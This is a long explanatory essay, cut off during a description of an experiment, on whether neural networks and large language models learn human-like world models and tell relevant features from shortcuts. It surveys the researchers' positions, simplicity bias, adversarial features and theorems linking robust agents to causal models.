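# Do AI systems know what matters in a task? The evidence on neural networks and human-like world models

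## What is claimed, and by whom

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers train it by giving it examples, comparing its answers with the right ones, and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce the error. They do not write rules for it or specify which parts of an example matter.

When a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands in a pasture, it does well on new photographs of cows in pastures but fails on a cow on a beach. A child who has only ever seen cows in fields still recognises the cow on the beach. The usual explanation is that the network relied partly on the grass. In the training photographs, grass predicted the answer nearly as well as the animal did, and nothing in training forced the network to distinguish the two.

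Many researchers think such cases reflect a general problem. They argue that people can ignore most of what they see in a task because they know roughly how the world works, and so know which details matter. Networks, they say, lack that knowledge and rely on whatever predicted the answer in training. In 2026, prominent researchers still make this argument about large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Other equally prominent researchers think LLMs already have this knowledge. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence, but also, to a surprising extent, about what words mean.

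### The terms

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out actions before taking them. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the modern idea back to him. A *world model* is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes, which can be used to make predictions and answer new questions. It can be partial and rough. A list of old questions with their answers does not qualify, because it cannot be used to answer a new one.

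A *relevant feature* is a property of the situation that the right answer or action depends on, such as the animal's build in the cow example. A *shortcut* is a property that predicts the right answer in the training data but not once conditions change. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a real example in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Researchers trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and found that it tended to classify a lesion as malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. In their data, pictures with rulers more often showed malignant lesions.

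The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases from which a network learned. Frequency matters as well as range because a network can learn very little from one cow on a beach among ten thousand in pastures. An *out-of-distribution test* uses cases that differ from the training distribution in a way the tester chooses. This lets the tester attribute any drop in accuracy to a specific change, such as a new background behind the same cow.

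Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the task. If the task were to guess which photographs came from farms, grass would be a sensible feature to rely on. The pasture photographs alone don't determine which task is meant, since "cow" and "cow on grass" fit them equally well. The child works out which one is meant using knowledge from outside the photographs.

### The frame problem

How a reasoner can tell what matters is an old puzzle in AI. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in 1969, when they were considering programs that reasoned by formal logic. If such a program is told that a robot has carried a cup from the kitchen to the hall, it can deduce that the cup is in the hall. But it can't deduce that the walls are still white unless someone adds a rule that carrying a cup doesn't change the color of the walls. With *m* actions and *n* facts, the programmer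 may need close to *m × n* rules, nearly all of them for facts that an action leaves unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to write these rules. Philosophers took up the broader and harder question of how a reasoner can tell which facts bear on an action when checking them all would take too much work. A world model helps to some extent, since a reasoner can run it forward and see what changes. But somebody or something still has to decide which facts matter enough to include in the model.

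Neural networks avoid the logical version of the puzzle because a trained network computes an answer directly from the input instead of consulting a list of facts. Any sense of relevance it has is stored in its weights, so the puzzle becomes whether training put the right sense of relevance there.

### Four claims that often pass for one

"The network doesn't know what matters" can mean at least four things. They call for different evidence.

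1. The network does not represent the relevant feature. Nothing in its activations (the intermediate values it computes between input and output) tracks the cow as distinct from the cow-with-grass. It would count against this if a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given property off the activations, could pick out cows on beaches and in car parks as well as in fields.
2. The network represents the relevant feature but does not use it. The information is there, and the answer comes from somewhere else. Here the telling evidence is an *intervention*: researchers alter the activations that carry the feature and see whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, the claim is wrong for that feature.
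3. The network uses the relevant feature but weighs it wrongly once conditions change. Animal and grass both push towards "cow". In a pasture they agree, so a bad balance between them costs nothing; on the beach the missing grass outweighs the animal that is present. Tests that set the two against each other would count against this claim if the answers followed the animal about as often as people's answers do.
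4. More scale will not mend the fault, where *scale* means the size of a model, of its training data and of the computation spent on it. This claim fails if the drop in accuracy under changed conditions shrinks towards the human drop as models grow, on test cases too new to have been in anyone's training data.

For a single network and a single feature, at most one of claims 1 to 3 can be true. Claim 4 is a forecast and is compatible with any of them. The public argument is hard to settle because claims 1 to 3 all predict a wrong answer about the beach cow. Failures like this are the easiest evidence to collect, but they show only that something is wrong, not which claim explains it. The difference matters in practice because a network that lacks the feature has to learn it, while one that gives it too little weight may need only a modest correction.

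A successful probe also leaves questions open, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes a checklist for experimenters, with formal definitions of when a world model counts as learned, emergent, causal and nontrivial.

### LeCun: learn from the senses, and drop what cannot be predicted

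Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta for years, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build world models. He uses the engineers' definition, in which a world model takes the state of the world at time *t* and an imagined action, and predicts the state at *t* + 1. A system with such a model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that is predicted to achieve its goal.

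In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost none of the systems sold as agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In September he told students at Sciences Po in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reported. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics because, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, manipulating symbols more or less is the reasoning in those fields.

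Part of LeCun's case is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds. Each eye has roughly a million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about a byte per second, which gives on the order of 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. That is about as much as the text that goes into a modern LLM, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun made the same comparison in Paris in July. Since the two quantities are roughly equal, the argument has to rest on the kind of data rather than the volume. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who agrees with LeCun about LLMs, pointed out in 2020 that blind children develop rich internal models without any visual input. This weakens the optic nerve calculation but doesn't rule out a broader argument from sensory data, since blind children still have touch, hearing and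 a body that moves.

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he also argues that the root of intelligence is the ability to find the information useful for prediction and eliminate the rest. His example is the ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume while leaving out the position and velocity of every molecule. Generative video models instead try to predict every pixel. Anyone can predict that a pen balanced on your hand will fall when you let go, but not exactly in which direction.

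LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has two parts that train together. An encoder turns the input into a compact representation, and a predictor forecasts the representation of what comes next. Training measures the forecast's error in that compact space, without reconstructing the pixels. Unpredictable details only add error, so the encoder learns to leave them out. The main hazard is collapse, where the encoder makes forecasting trivial by giving the same output for every input, which the designers have to prevent.

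This comes closer than anything else in the debate to a worked-out mechanism for ignoring things. It discards what is unpredictable, such as the movement of single blades of grass. But the pasture behind a cow is highly predictable, since it barely changes from one frame to the next, and it isn't clear that the training discards it. The method could therefore remove noise and still keep shortcuts, such as using the pasture to recognize the cow. Acting in the world might remove shortcuts too, since a system that drives cows from field to road sees them leave the grass behind, but that would need to be shown. LeCun also has a financial stake in the answer, having raised over $1 billion for AMI Labs on the strength of this approach.

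### Marcus: explicit, structured knowledge

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) argues that AI systems should represent and reason over detailed, structured internal models of the world. His central claim is that systems that don't do this will continue to get some things right without understanding them, and will be least dependable when circumstances differ from the training data.

His clearest example is a simple network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, but shown only even ones, which end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically answers 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is "repeat the number". The network has a separate output unit for each digit, and the right answer for the last unit was 0 in every training example, so training never pushed that unit towards 1. What the other three units learned about copying did not carry over to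 it. The network's answer is still consistent with its data, because "repeat the first three digits, then write 0" fits every training example as well as the human rule does. The network and the person differ in *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when the data allow several.

By mid-2025 Marcus was making the same case against much larger systems. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* he defines world models as persistent, stable, updatable internal representations of some set of entities, and argues that LLMs have none. When asked, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game. Marcus takes this as proof of claim 1, that the model of the board is missing. The example fits claim 2 at least as well, because something in the network encoded the rule well enough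 for ChatGPT to state it.

Another of his examples is about relevance itself. The computer scientist Vered Shwartz showed video-description models a clip of a monkey that climbs into a bus, snatches a bag from beside the driver and leaves. People mentioned the theft, but one model described the monkey riding along, exploring the dashboard and hopping out, and left out the bag. This is a clear case of missing the point, but it is a single clip, and the essay collects failures of 2025 models without counting successes.

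Marcus and LeCun agree that LLMs fall short but disagree about nearly everything else. When LeCun left Meta, Marcus took his side, but added that LeCun does not understand what a world model needs to be. *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* argues that a world model must be full of explicit, directly retrievable knowledge about time, space, causality, people and objects, and that JEPA gives only another opaque network that does not lend itself to reasoning. They therefore disagree about format, since LeCun would accept a learned representation that nobody can read, provided it predicts well.

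Marcus objects that nobody can look inside an LLM and point to where it stores its information about a given person. One difficulty with this stricter standard is that nobody can do that with a brain either. If people have world models anyway, then being unable to locate one can't disqualify a machine, and the argument has to return to what the machine can and can't do.

### Mitchell: causal, abstract, usable

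Mitchell's position is more open than either of these, and easier to test. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (2023), she writes that people have abstracted models that reflect the causes of events, not merely correlations among them, and use these models to plan in unfamiliar situations and to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Current AI seems to her to lack such models. She recalls a Tesla driver whose car kept braking at the same spot for no apparent reason. A billboard beside the road showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car's vision system had recognised the sign correctly but missed the context that made it irrelevant.

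In her later essay on LLMs, Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. At the bottom is a look-up table, which can return only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator with gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell accepts that LLMs have something like maps, and perhaps orreries when they keep track of who is doing what in a story. She knows of little evidence that they have simulators.

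The scale makes the argument much clearer by replacing "does it have a world model?" with "which new questions can it answer?" It also shows how two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same result, if one counts a map as a world model and the other requires a simulator. Mitchell does not hold claim 4. In 2023 she called it an open question whether existing methods would get there.

### Sutskever, Hinton and Ng: the model is already there

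Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known statement of the opposite view while he was chief scientist of OpenAI. In an interview that Mitchell quotes, he said that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network trained to predict the next word in many different texts learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of that world. The reasoning seems to be that a network will better predict the next word in "She let go of the glass and it..." if it represents what happens to dropped glasses. Trillions of words of text contain far too many such sentences to memorise, and a compact model of the world would be an efficient way to predict how they continue.

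A world model would help with prediction, but training won't necessarily find one. Training rewards anything that lowers the error, including an enormous *bag of heuristics*, many narrow rules that together give mostly correct answers without one compact model behind them. According to Quanta Magazine, this is what today's systems appear to have. Marcus now counts Sutskever among the insiders with doubts about LLMs. Even if he is right, someone can doubt that LLMs lead to general intelligence and still think they learn a world model.

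Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, agrees with Sutskever. Quanta names him among the experts to whom it seemed obvious that an LLM must contain a small-scale model of reality. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and teacher, recalls in *Does AI Understand the World?* that he and Hinton agreed in conversation that LLMs understand the world.

Ng says there is no accepted scientific test for understanding, so he regards whether LLMs understand the world as a question for philosophy. He still thinks they build models complex enough that he is comfortable saying they understand the world to some extent. He offers two pieces of evidence. One is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in a board game, whose activations contain the state of the board. The other is that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English also follows them in other languages,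 which he finds very hard to explain without some understanding.

Ng says the Othello result leaves him with little doubt that LLMs trained on human text also build world models. Mitchell does not go that far. She accepts the result as a proof of principle but sees a wide gap between a world of 64 squares and the one people live in. Even for Othello, she says, a humanlike model would do more than represent the position of the pieces. It would also cope with unusual moves and adapt to new variations of the game. Ng and Mitchell could both be right, since he is talking about whether the representation exists and she is talking about how far it extends.

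Researchers in language processing were as divided as the field's leaders. When a 2022 survey asked them whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in some non-trivial sense, they split almost evenly.

Two further objections apply to both camps. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* replies to Marcus that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. That seems right, though limited, and it means a fair test must also be given to people. Gupta and Pruthi argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a genuine world model is not enough to call a system's understanding human-like. If so, Ng needs a further argument to get from "builds models" to "understands". That argument isn't needed to study the narrower question of whether a system picks out the relevant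 features.

### Shah's prediction

In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on AI safety, started from the sceptics' observation but reached a different forecast (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019). He argued that the world contains many features a system could use to make good predictions. If a system only has to predict within a narrow distribution, as he said of all AI systems at the time, it can rely on many features that people don't use because they fail on the rest of the distribution. Grass, for example, is a good sign of cows on a farm but not elsewhere. Shah therefore expected more powerful systems to arrive at features "broadly similar" to human ones, among them objects, causes, three-dimensional space, agency and deception. He cared about this because such systems would be easier for people to understand and check.

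LeCun, Marcus and Mitchell would all accept that narrow training leaves room for odd features. The further claim that broader training leads to *human* features is less secure. Many sets of features might work well across a wide distribution, and the ones humans evolved need not be the only good ones. Robert Long, one of the interviewers, raised this point and asked why a system wouldn't go past human features to something better. Shah thought it eventually would, but that it would pass through human features on the way. He called this part raw intuition, without much of an argument behind it.

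Shah's argument is also about breadth more than size. He spoke of systems getting more powerful, but his reasoning depends on the range of cases a system has to handle. It gives no reason to expect that a network ten times larger, trained on the same pasture photographs, would rely more on the cow. In practice, model size and breadth of data have mostly grown together, so it is hard to tell from the finished models which of the two caused an improvement. Still, Shah's prediction is falsifiable. If he was right, claim 4 is false, and models should rely less on shortcuts as their training data becomes broader.

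## Theory: when training teaches a network what matters

Shah's forecast assumes that a learner drops a feature once it stops being useful. A small calculation shows how much this depends on the training data, even for a learner that makes no mistakes.

### Two cues

Suppose a program must tell cows from camels in photographs, and the two animals are equally common. It has two yes-or-no cues. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) is right in 95% of the training photographs. The shape (no hump for cows, a hump for camels) is right in 90%, because a fence sometimes hides the hump and a load on an animal's back sometimes looks like one. The cues are independent given the animal, so for each animal a misleading shape is equally common on grass and sand.

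Bayes' rule gives each cue a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the shape. The program adds a cue's weight if the cue indicates a cow, subtracts it if the cue indicates a camel, and answers "cow" if the total is positive. When the cues agree, the total is 5.14 or −5.14, and the answer has a 99.4% chance of being right. When they conflict, the program follows the background, whose weight is larger by 0.75, and the answer has about a 68% chance of being right.

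So the shape affects the program's confidence but never its answer. The best possible predictor follows the background whenever the cues conflict, and it scores 95%.

Suppose the next photographs come from a region where camels graze on grass and cattle stand in dust, so the background indicates the correct animal only 10% of the time.

| Background | Shape | Share of training photographs | Share after the change |
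|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 9% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | 1% |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | 81% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 9% |

The predictor that was the best possible now scores 10%, while a program that followed the shape would still score 90%. When the cues agree, the old predictor still assigns 99.4% probability to its answer, but that answer is now right half the time.

The program weighed the evidence in its training photographs perfectly, so better learning from the same photographs would not have helped. On those photographs, following the shape is the less accurate rule by five percentage points, so any training method that rewards accuracy will move away from it. Knowing that a camel keeps its hump on grass would help, because the training data alone cannot show which cue will stay reliable. This is a pure case of claim 3 from the list above, since the program has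 both features and uses both, but with weights that suit only the old conditions.

The same numbers show why broad training data matters. If a fraction *f* of the training photographs came from the second region, the background would give the right answer in 0.95 − 0.85*f* of them. That falls below the shape's 0.90 once *f* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. Above that fraction, the best predictor uses the shape, and this requires no knowledge of camels. If all the photographs came from the first region, adding a million more from there would leave the background as the best predictor. This supports Shah's argument but also shows its limit, because whoever collects the 6% needs some idea of what might change.

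### When the data leave the choice open

In the example, the wrong cue predicts the training labels better than the right one, but often the two predict them equally well. If the shape were also right 95% of the time, "follow the background" and "follow the shape" would score the same on new photographs from the first region. In the second region, following the background would score 10% and following the shape would score 95%.

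D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their main result is that such predictors can behave very differently when conditions change, even if their training differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random starting weights. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and predictions from health records.

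This makes the usual test of a network much less informative than it looks. Engineers normally train a network on some of their data and test it on the rest. Two networks can score equally well on that test and still rely on different features. So a claim like "neural networks rely on the background" may be true of one network but not of another trained the same way on the same data.

But when several rules are equally good, networks tend to settle on whichever feature is easiest for them to compute. Researchers call this inductive bias *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested the strength of this bias using artificial data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, but one was much simpler than the rest. Some of the data were images that paired a handwritten digit with a small photograph.

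After training, the experimenters scrambled one feature at a time so that it no longer carried any information about the label. They then measured how often a network ranked a random example from one class above a random example from the other, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The networks still scored 1.00 when the complex features were scrambled, but fell to about 0.5 when only the simple feature was, even though the complex features were still enough for a perfect score. The result held across several network designs, optimizers and forms of regularization (standard ways to discourage a network from fitting its data too closely).

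The ideal predictor in the two-cue calculation at least used the shape to decide how sure to be, but these networks didn't use the complex features. That fits claim 1 or claim 2 better than claim 3. Scrambling can't distinguish claim 1 from claim 2, because it measures only the output.

It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary data. Nobody can list the features in a real photograph, rank them by simplicity and scramble one without changing the others. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They supplied a definition and rigorously established the simplicity bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far shallower than most networks in use.

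Simplicity bias is also a large part of why networks work. Many complicated rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner with no preference for simple ones would be unlikely to get new cases right. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews the benefits and harms of this bias and adds that, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, a network can serve some groups worse than others because their examples are more complex *for the network*. In the camel pictures, the animal is obvious to a child, but a network may well find the grass easier because grass is one small pattern repeated across the picture, while a hump is a relation between edges that lie far apart. Tests on photographs have since measured how often image classifiers take such shortcuts.

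### Useful patterns that people cannot see

So far it has been easy to say which cue matters, because everyone agrees that a camel on grass is a camel. Adversarial examples make this harder. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered so that a network gets it wrong, often by changing the pixels too little for a person to notice. The error looks like a bug in the network, because nothing relevant in the picture seems to have changed.

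Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that an adversarial change to an image does alter something relevant to its label. They divide the features that predict a label into robust ones, which still predict it after a small alteration of the image, and non-robust ones, which don't. Non-robust features are faint patterns that people can't see or make sense of, but they predict the label on new photographs as well as on old ones. Using them improves accuracy, so a network trained for accuracy tends to rely on them. An attacker can then change the faint pattern from one that predicts "dog" to one that predicts "cat" without changing the dog that people see.

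Their best evidence is an experiment with relabelled images:

1. Take a set of training photographs and a network already trained on them.
2. Alter each photograph very slightly so that the network puts it in some other class, chosen at random.
3. Replace the label with that wrong class. A picture that anyone would call a dog now has the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

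To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with random labels, useless for learning what a cat looks like. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. Only the faint pattern added in step 2 connected the pictures to their labels, so that pattern must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. In another version, the experimenters picked the wrong class by a fixed rule, so that, say, every dog was labeled a cat. Relying on the visible animal would then give wrong answers on the ordinary test, but the new network still did better than chance. In the reverse experiment, they removed the non-robust features from the training images, and ordinary training then produced a network with some resistance to adversarial alterations.

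Later papers have objected in several ways. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), the theory leaves out adversarial examples that really are bugs, because they use no predictive feature and instead exploit a blind spot in one network's weights. The relabelling experiment doesn't rule these out, since it shows only that some adversarial alterations carry useful patterns.

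*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the faint patterns are less useful than natural features, because a network trained on them alone can learn the labels of one classification task but not good general representations of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may respond to small details that people also recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can disturb these details without making the whole object unrecognizable.

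Still, whether a network has learned what matters depends on the standard used to judge it as well as on the network. Ilyas and colleagues say that people specify what counts as robust, and that this notion doesn't match the geometry of the data. For prediction, a faint pattern that shows up in photographs of cats is as good a sign of a cat as whiskers are. People call the pattern irrelevant because they can't see it and because a change that looks small to the human eye destroys it.

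That doesn't make the human standard arbitrary, since people set the task. But it does show that calling a feature a "shortcut" is incomplete without saying which changes of conditions count. The faint patterns remain reliable when the photographer changes, but an attacker can make them fail. Similarly, the hump is still a useful cue when the animal is on grass, but not when a fence hides it.

### An agent that withstands every change

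If relevance depends on a list of possible changes, what must a system know to cope with all of them? One old answer, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, comes from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, but the theorem proves much less than this slogan. Even a regulator that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved something closer to the slogan. They work with causal models. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of how often things occur together, it also gives the result of reaching in and changing something. They measure an agent by its *regret*, written *δ*, which is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. They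 assume the following:

- A finite set of variables describes the environment and includes every common cause.
- The agent makes one decision, and the decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. Labelling a photograph qualifies. Driving a car does not.
- The best decision depends on how the variables are distributed. Otherwise one fixed decision would always do, and the agent would need to know nothing.
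- The agent keeps its regret to at most *δ* after every "local" change to the environment, and after every random mixture of such changes, without retraining. A local change sets a variable to some value, or remaps its values, without regard to the other variables.

The agent is also told which change has happened. This makes its task easier and the result stronger. An agent that can cope without being told can also cope when told, so it needs at least the same knowledge when it isn't told.

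Under these conditions, the choices of an agent with zero regret completely determine the causal model of everything that affects its score, including variables it never observes, except in environments so finely balanced that they have probability zero. If regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to *δ*. Conversely, a good approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

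The proof infers a probability from the point at which an agent switches its bet. Suppose a drug gives a patient an 80% chance of recovery, and an agent wins a point for correctly betting on whether the patient recovers. To work out the 80% from the bets alone, an observer offers bets in which the patient gets the drug with probability *q* and otherwise cannot recover. A good agent bets on recovery at *q* = 1 and against it at *q* = 0. The overall chance of recovery is 0.8*q*, so the agent should switch where that equals one half, at *q* = 0.625. The observer divides one half by the observed switching point, 0.625, and gets 0.8.

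Then the observer repeats the procedure with the drug withheld. If the agent switches at a different point, the drug affects recovery, and the observer can draw an arrow from one to the other in the causal diagram. Regret makes the switching point less precise. With *δ* = 0.05, the agent could switch anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.66, and the observer would infer a chance of recovery between 0.76 and 0.84. The full proof uses more elaborate mixtures to work backwards from the score through longer chains of causes.

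This generalizes the lesson of the two cues. Ordinary training data show how often features and labels occur together. Richens and Everitt point out that these frequencies don't in general reveal which causes which, so adapting to new conditions implicitly requires finding causes. If neither the data nor the designer's assumptions identify the causes, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes, however large the network. Even unlabeled data from the new setting can help, because they show what has shifted.

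### An agent that reaches many goals

The 2024 theorem covers a single decision in a changing world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that acts over many steps in a world that stays the same. It challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no internal one.

The environment here has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice among several such sequences. For every such goal, it must succeed with probability at least (1 − *δ*) times the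 best achievable, so *δ* is now a failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that an observer can extract an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices alone, with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at *n* = 101 but about 0.75 at *n* = 2, which is too loose to be useful. Even an agent with *δ* = 0.9 must have a fairly accurate model if it keeps to that rate over long enough goals. The bound is weakest for rare transitions, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be large relative to a tiny *P*.

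The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches its choice. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The observer asks the agent to push the door 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most *r* times or having it open more than *r* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. It should choose "more than *r*" when *r* is small and switch to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches about 30. The observer divides the value of *r* at the switch by 100 to get the probability that the door opens. The same procedure works for every state, action and outcome.

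A companion theorem shows that agents that care only about their next step need no world model, and that an observer can learn nothing useful about any transition probability from their choices. An agent that gets a single push at one of two doors only needs to know which door opens more often. Labelling a photograph in one shot looks much more like this case than like carrying out a long plan, so the 2025 theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in an image classifier.

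According to the same paper, coping with new conditions requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals under the old ones. If two features of a state always change together, an agent can predict the next state perfectly without knowing which feature causes the other to change. It can then reach any goal under the conditions it knows, but still fail when the two features no longer change together. So an agent could have an accurate world model in the sense of this theorem and still make a shortcut error, such as misidentifying the camel on grass.

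### What the theorems leave open

Both results show that an agent contains a model if it performs well enough, but it is doubtful that any real system performs that well. The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every local change to every variable in the environment. People don't meet that standard either. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would contain part of the causal model, but their theorems don't prove it.

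The 2025 assumptions are also hard to meet outside a small artificial world. Real environments are rarely finite and fully visible, and some actions can't be undone, which breaks the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. When Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee of accuracy. Their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This suggests the worst-case assumption is stronger than necessary, at least in a world of 20 states.

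Several papers have since loosened the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only low *average* regret over a set of test goals and allows agents that act partly at random. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to sequences of decisions in which earlier choices affect later conditions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers random behaviour and environments that the agent sees only in part. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough for the proof, such as a choice between betting that the door will open several times in a row and betting that it will stay shut several times in a row. Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to hidden states is odd. It holds even if the agent can see nothing at all, because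 the best strategy for the test goals is to make one well-chosen first move and then wander at random. Such an agent can reach a goal without realizing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the hidden world. Cifuentes also suspects that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

The most direct criticism is about the demand for uniform competence. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a less-than-optimal agent that chooses its action from the current state alone can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 100% as goals get longer. Many real agents have a memory, so the proof doesn't cover them, but the paper's broader observation doesn't depend on this restriction. An agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of parts of the world that its plans don't touch, while one critical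 step, such as logging in to a website, decides whether a whole task succeeds.

They therefore replace the global guarantee with one for each transition separately. For an agent that does well on goals built around a single transition, the error in its implied estimate of that transition is at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*).

This bound shrinks faster with *n* than the earlier one when *δ* is small. Their checking procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent's knowledge of a step that the tester already understands, but it can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar world works. Even so, the result comes closer than the original theorems to how people seem to understand a situation, knowing the important parts well and the rest only vaguely. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must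 draw distinctions that its goals never test.

Even a system that met the assumptions would not necessarily have a human-like model. The theorems show that the agent's choices contain the information, but an observer has to turn it into a model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. By Nayebi's count, the number of test goals needed grows as *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In the 20-state environment, with *n* = 50, that is on the order of 100,000. An agent could pass with a stored table of 100,000 correct first moves and a routine for getting around. On the scale Mitchell borrowed from Andreas, that would be mostly a look-up table. Transfer tests are needed to find out whether the knowledge also lets a system handle tasks unlike those it has met.

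Human models differ in content too. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), people often work with causal models that are incomplete and only roughly right, but good enough to guide action. The theorems require more complete and accurate models than these. However, people can also think about what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug, and the theorems don't guarantee a model that can answer such questions. Nayebi shows that even a perfect record of what each action leads to doesn't in general settle them.

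The theorems also take the variables or states as given, and neither proof requires them to correspond to cows, humps and pastures. They could be built from the faint pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, provided those patterns stayed predictive through all the changes considered. The 2024 theorem supports part of Shah's prediction, since a system that copes with enough changes must have learned what causes what, but not his further guess that the system will divide the world up the way people do.

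## Image classifiers tested outside their training conditions

The two-cue calculation predicts errors whenever cues that agreed in training conflict. Since 2018, researchers have built such cases for image classifiers by combining the shape of one object with the surface of another, moving objects onto new backgrounds, and photographing ordinary objects from odd angles in odd places. Most of the networks they tested had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Many were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect small patterns anywhere in a picture and combine them, layer by layer, into larger ones.

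### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether CNNs recognise an object by its shape or by its texture, the repeating pattern of its surface. In an ordinary photograph both point to the same answer, so they made pictures in which the two disagree:

1. They collected photographs of objects, such as a cat on a white background, and close-ups of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly.
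2. A program repainted each object with a texture from another picture. This gave 1,280 images, among them a cat with the skin of an elephant.
3. People saw an image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same images.
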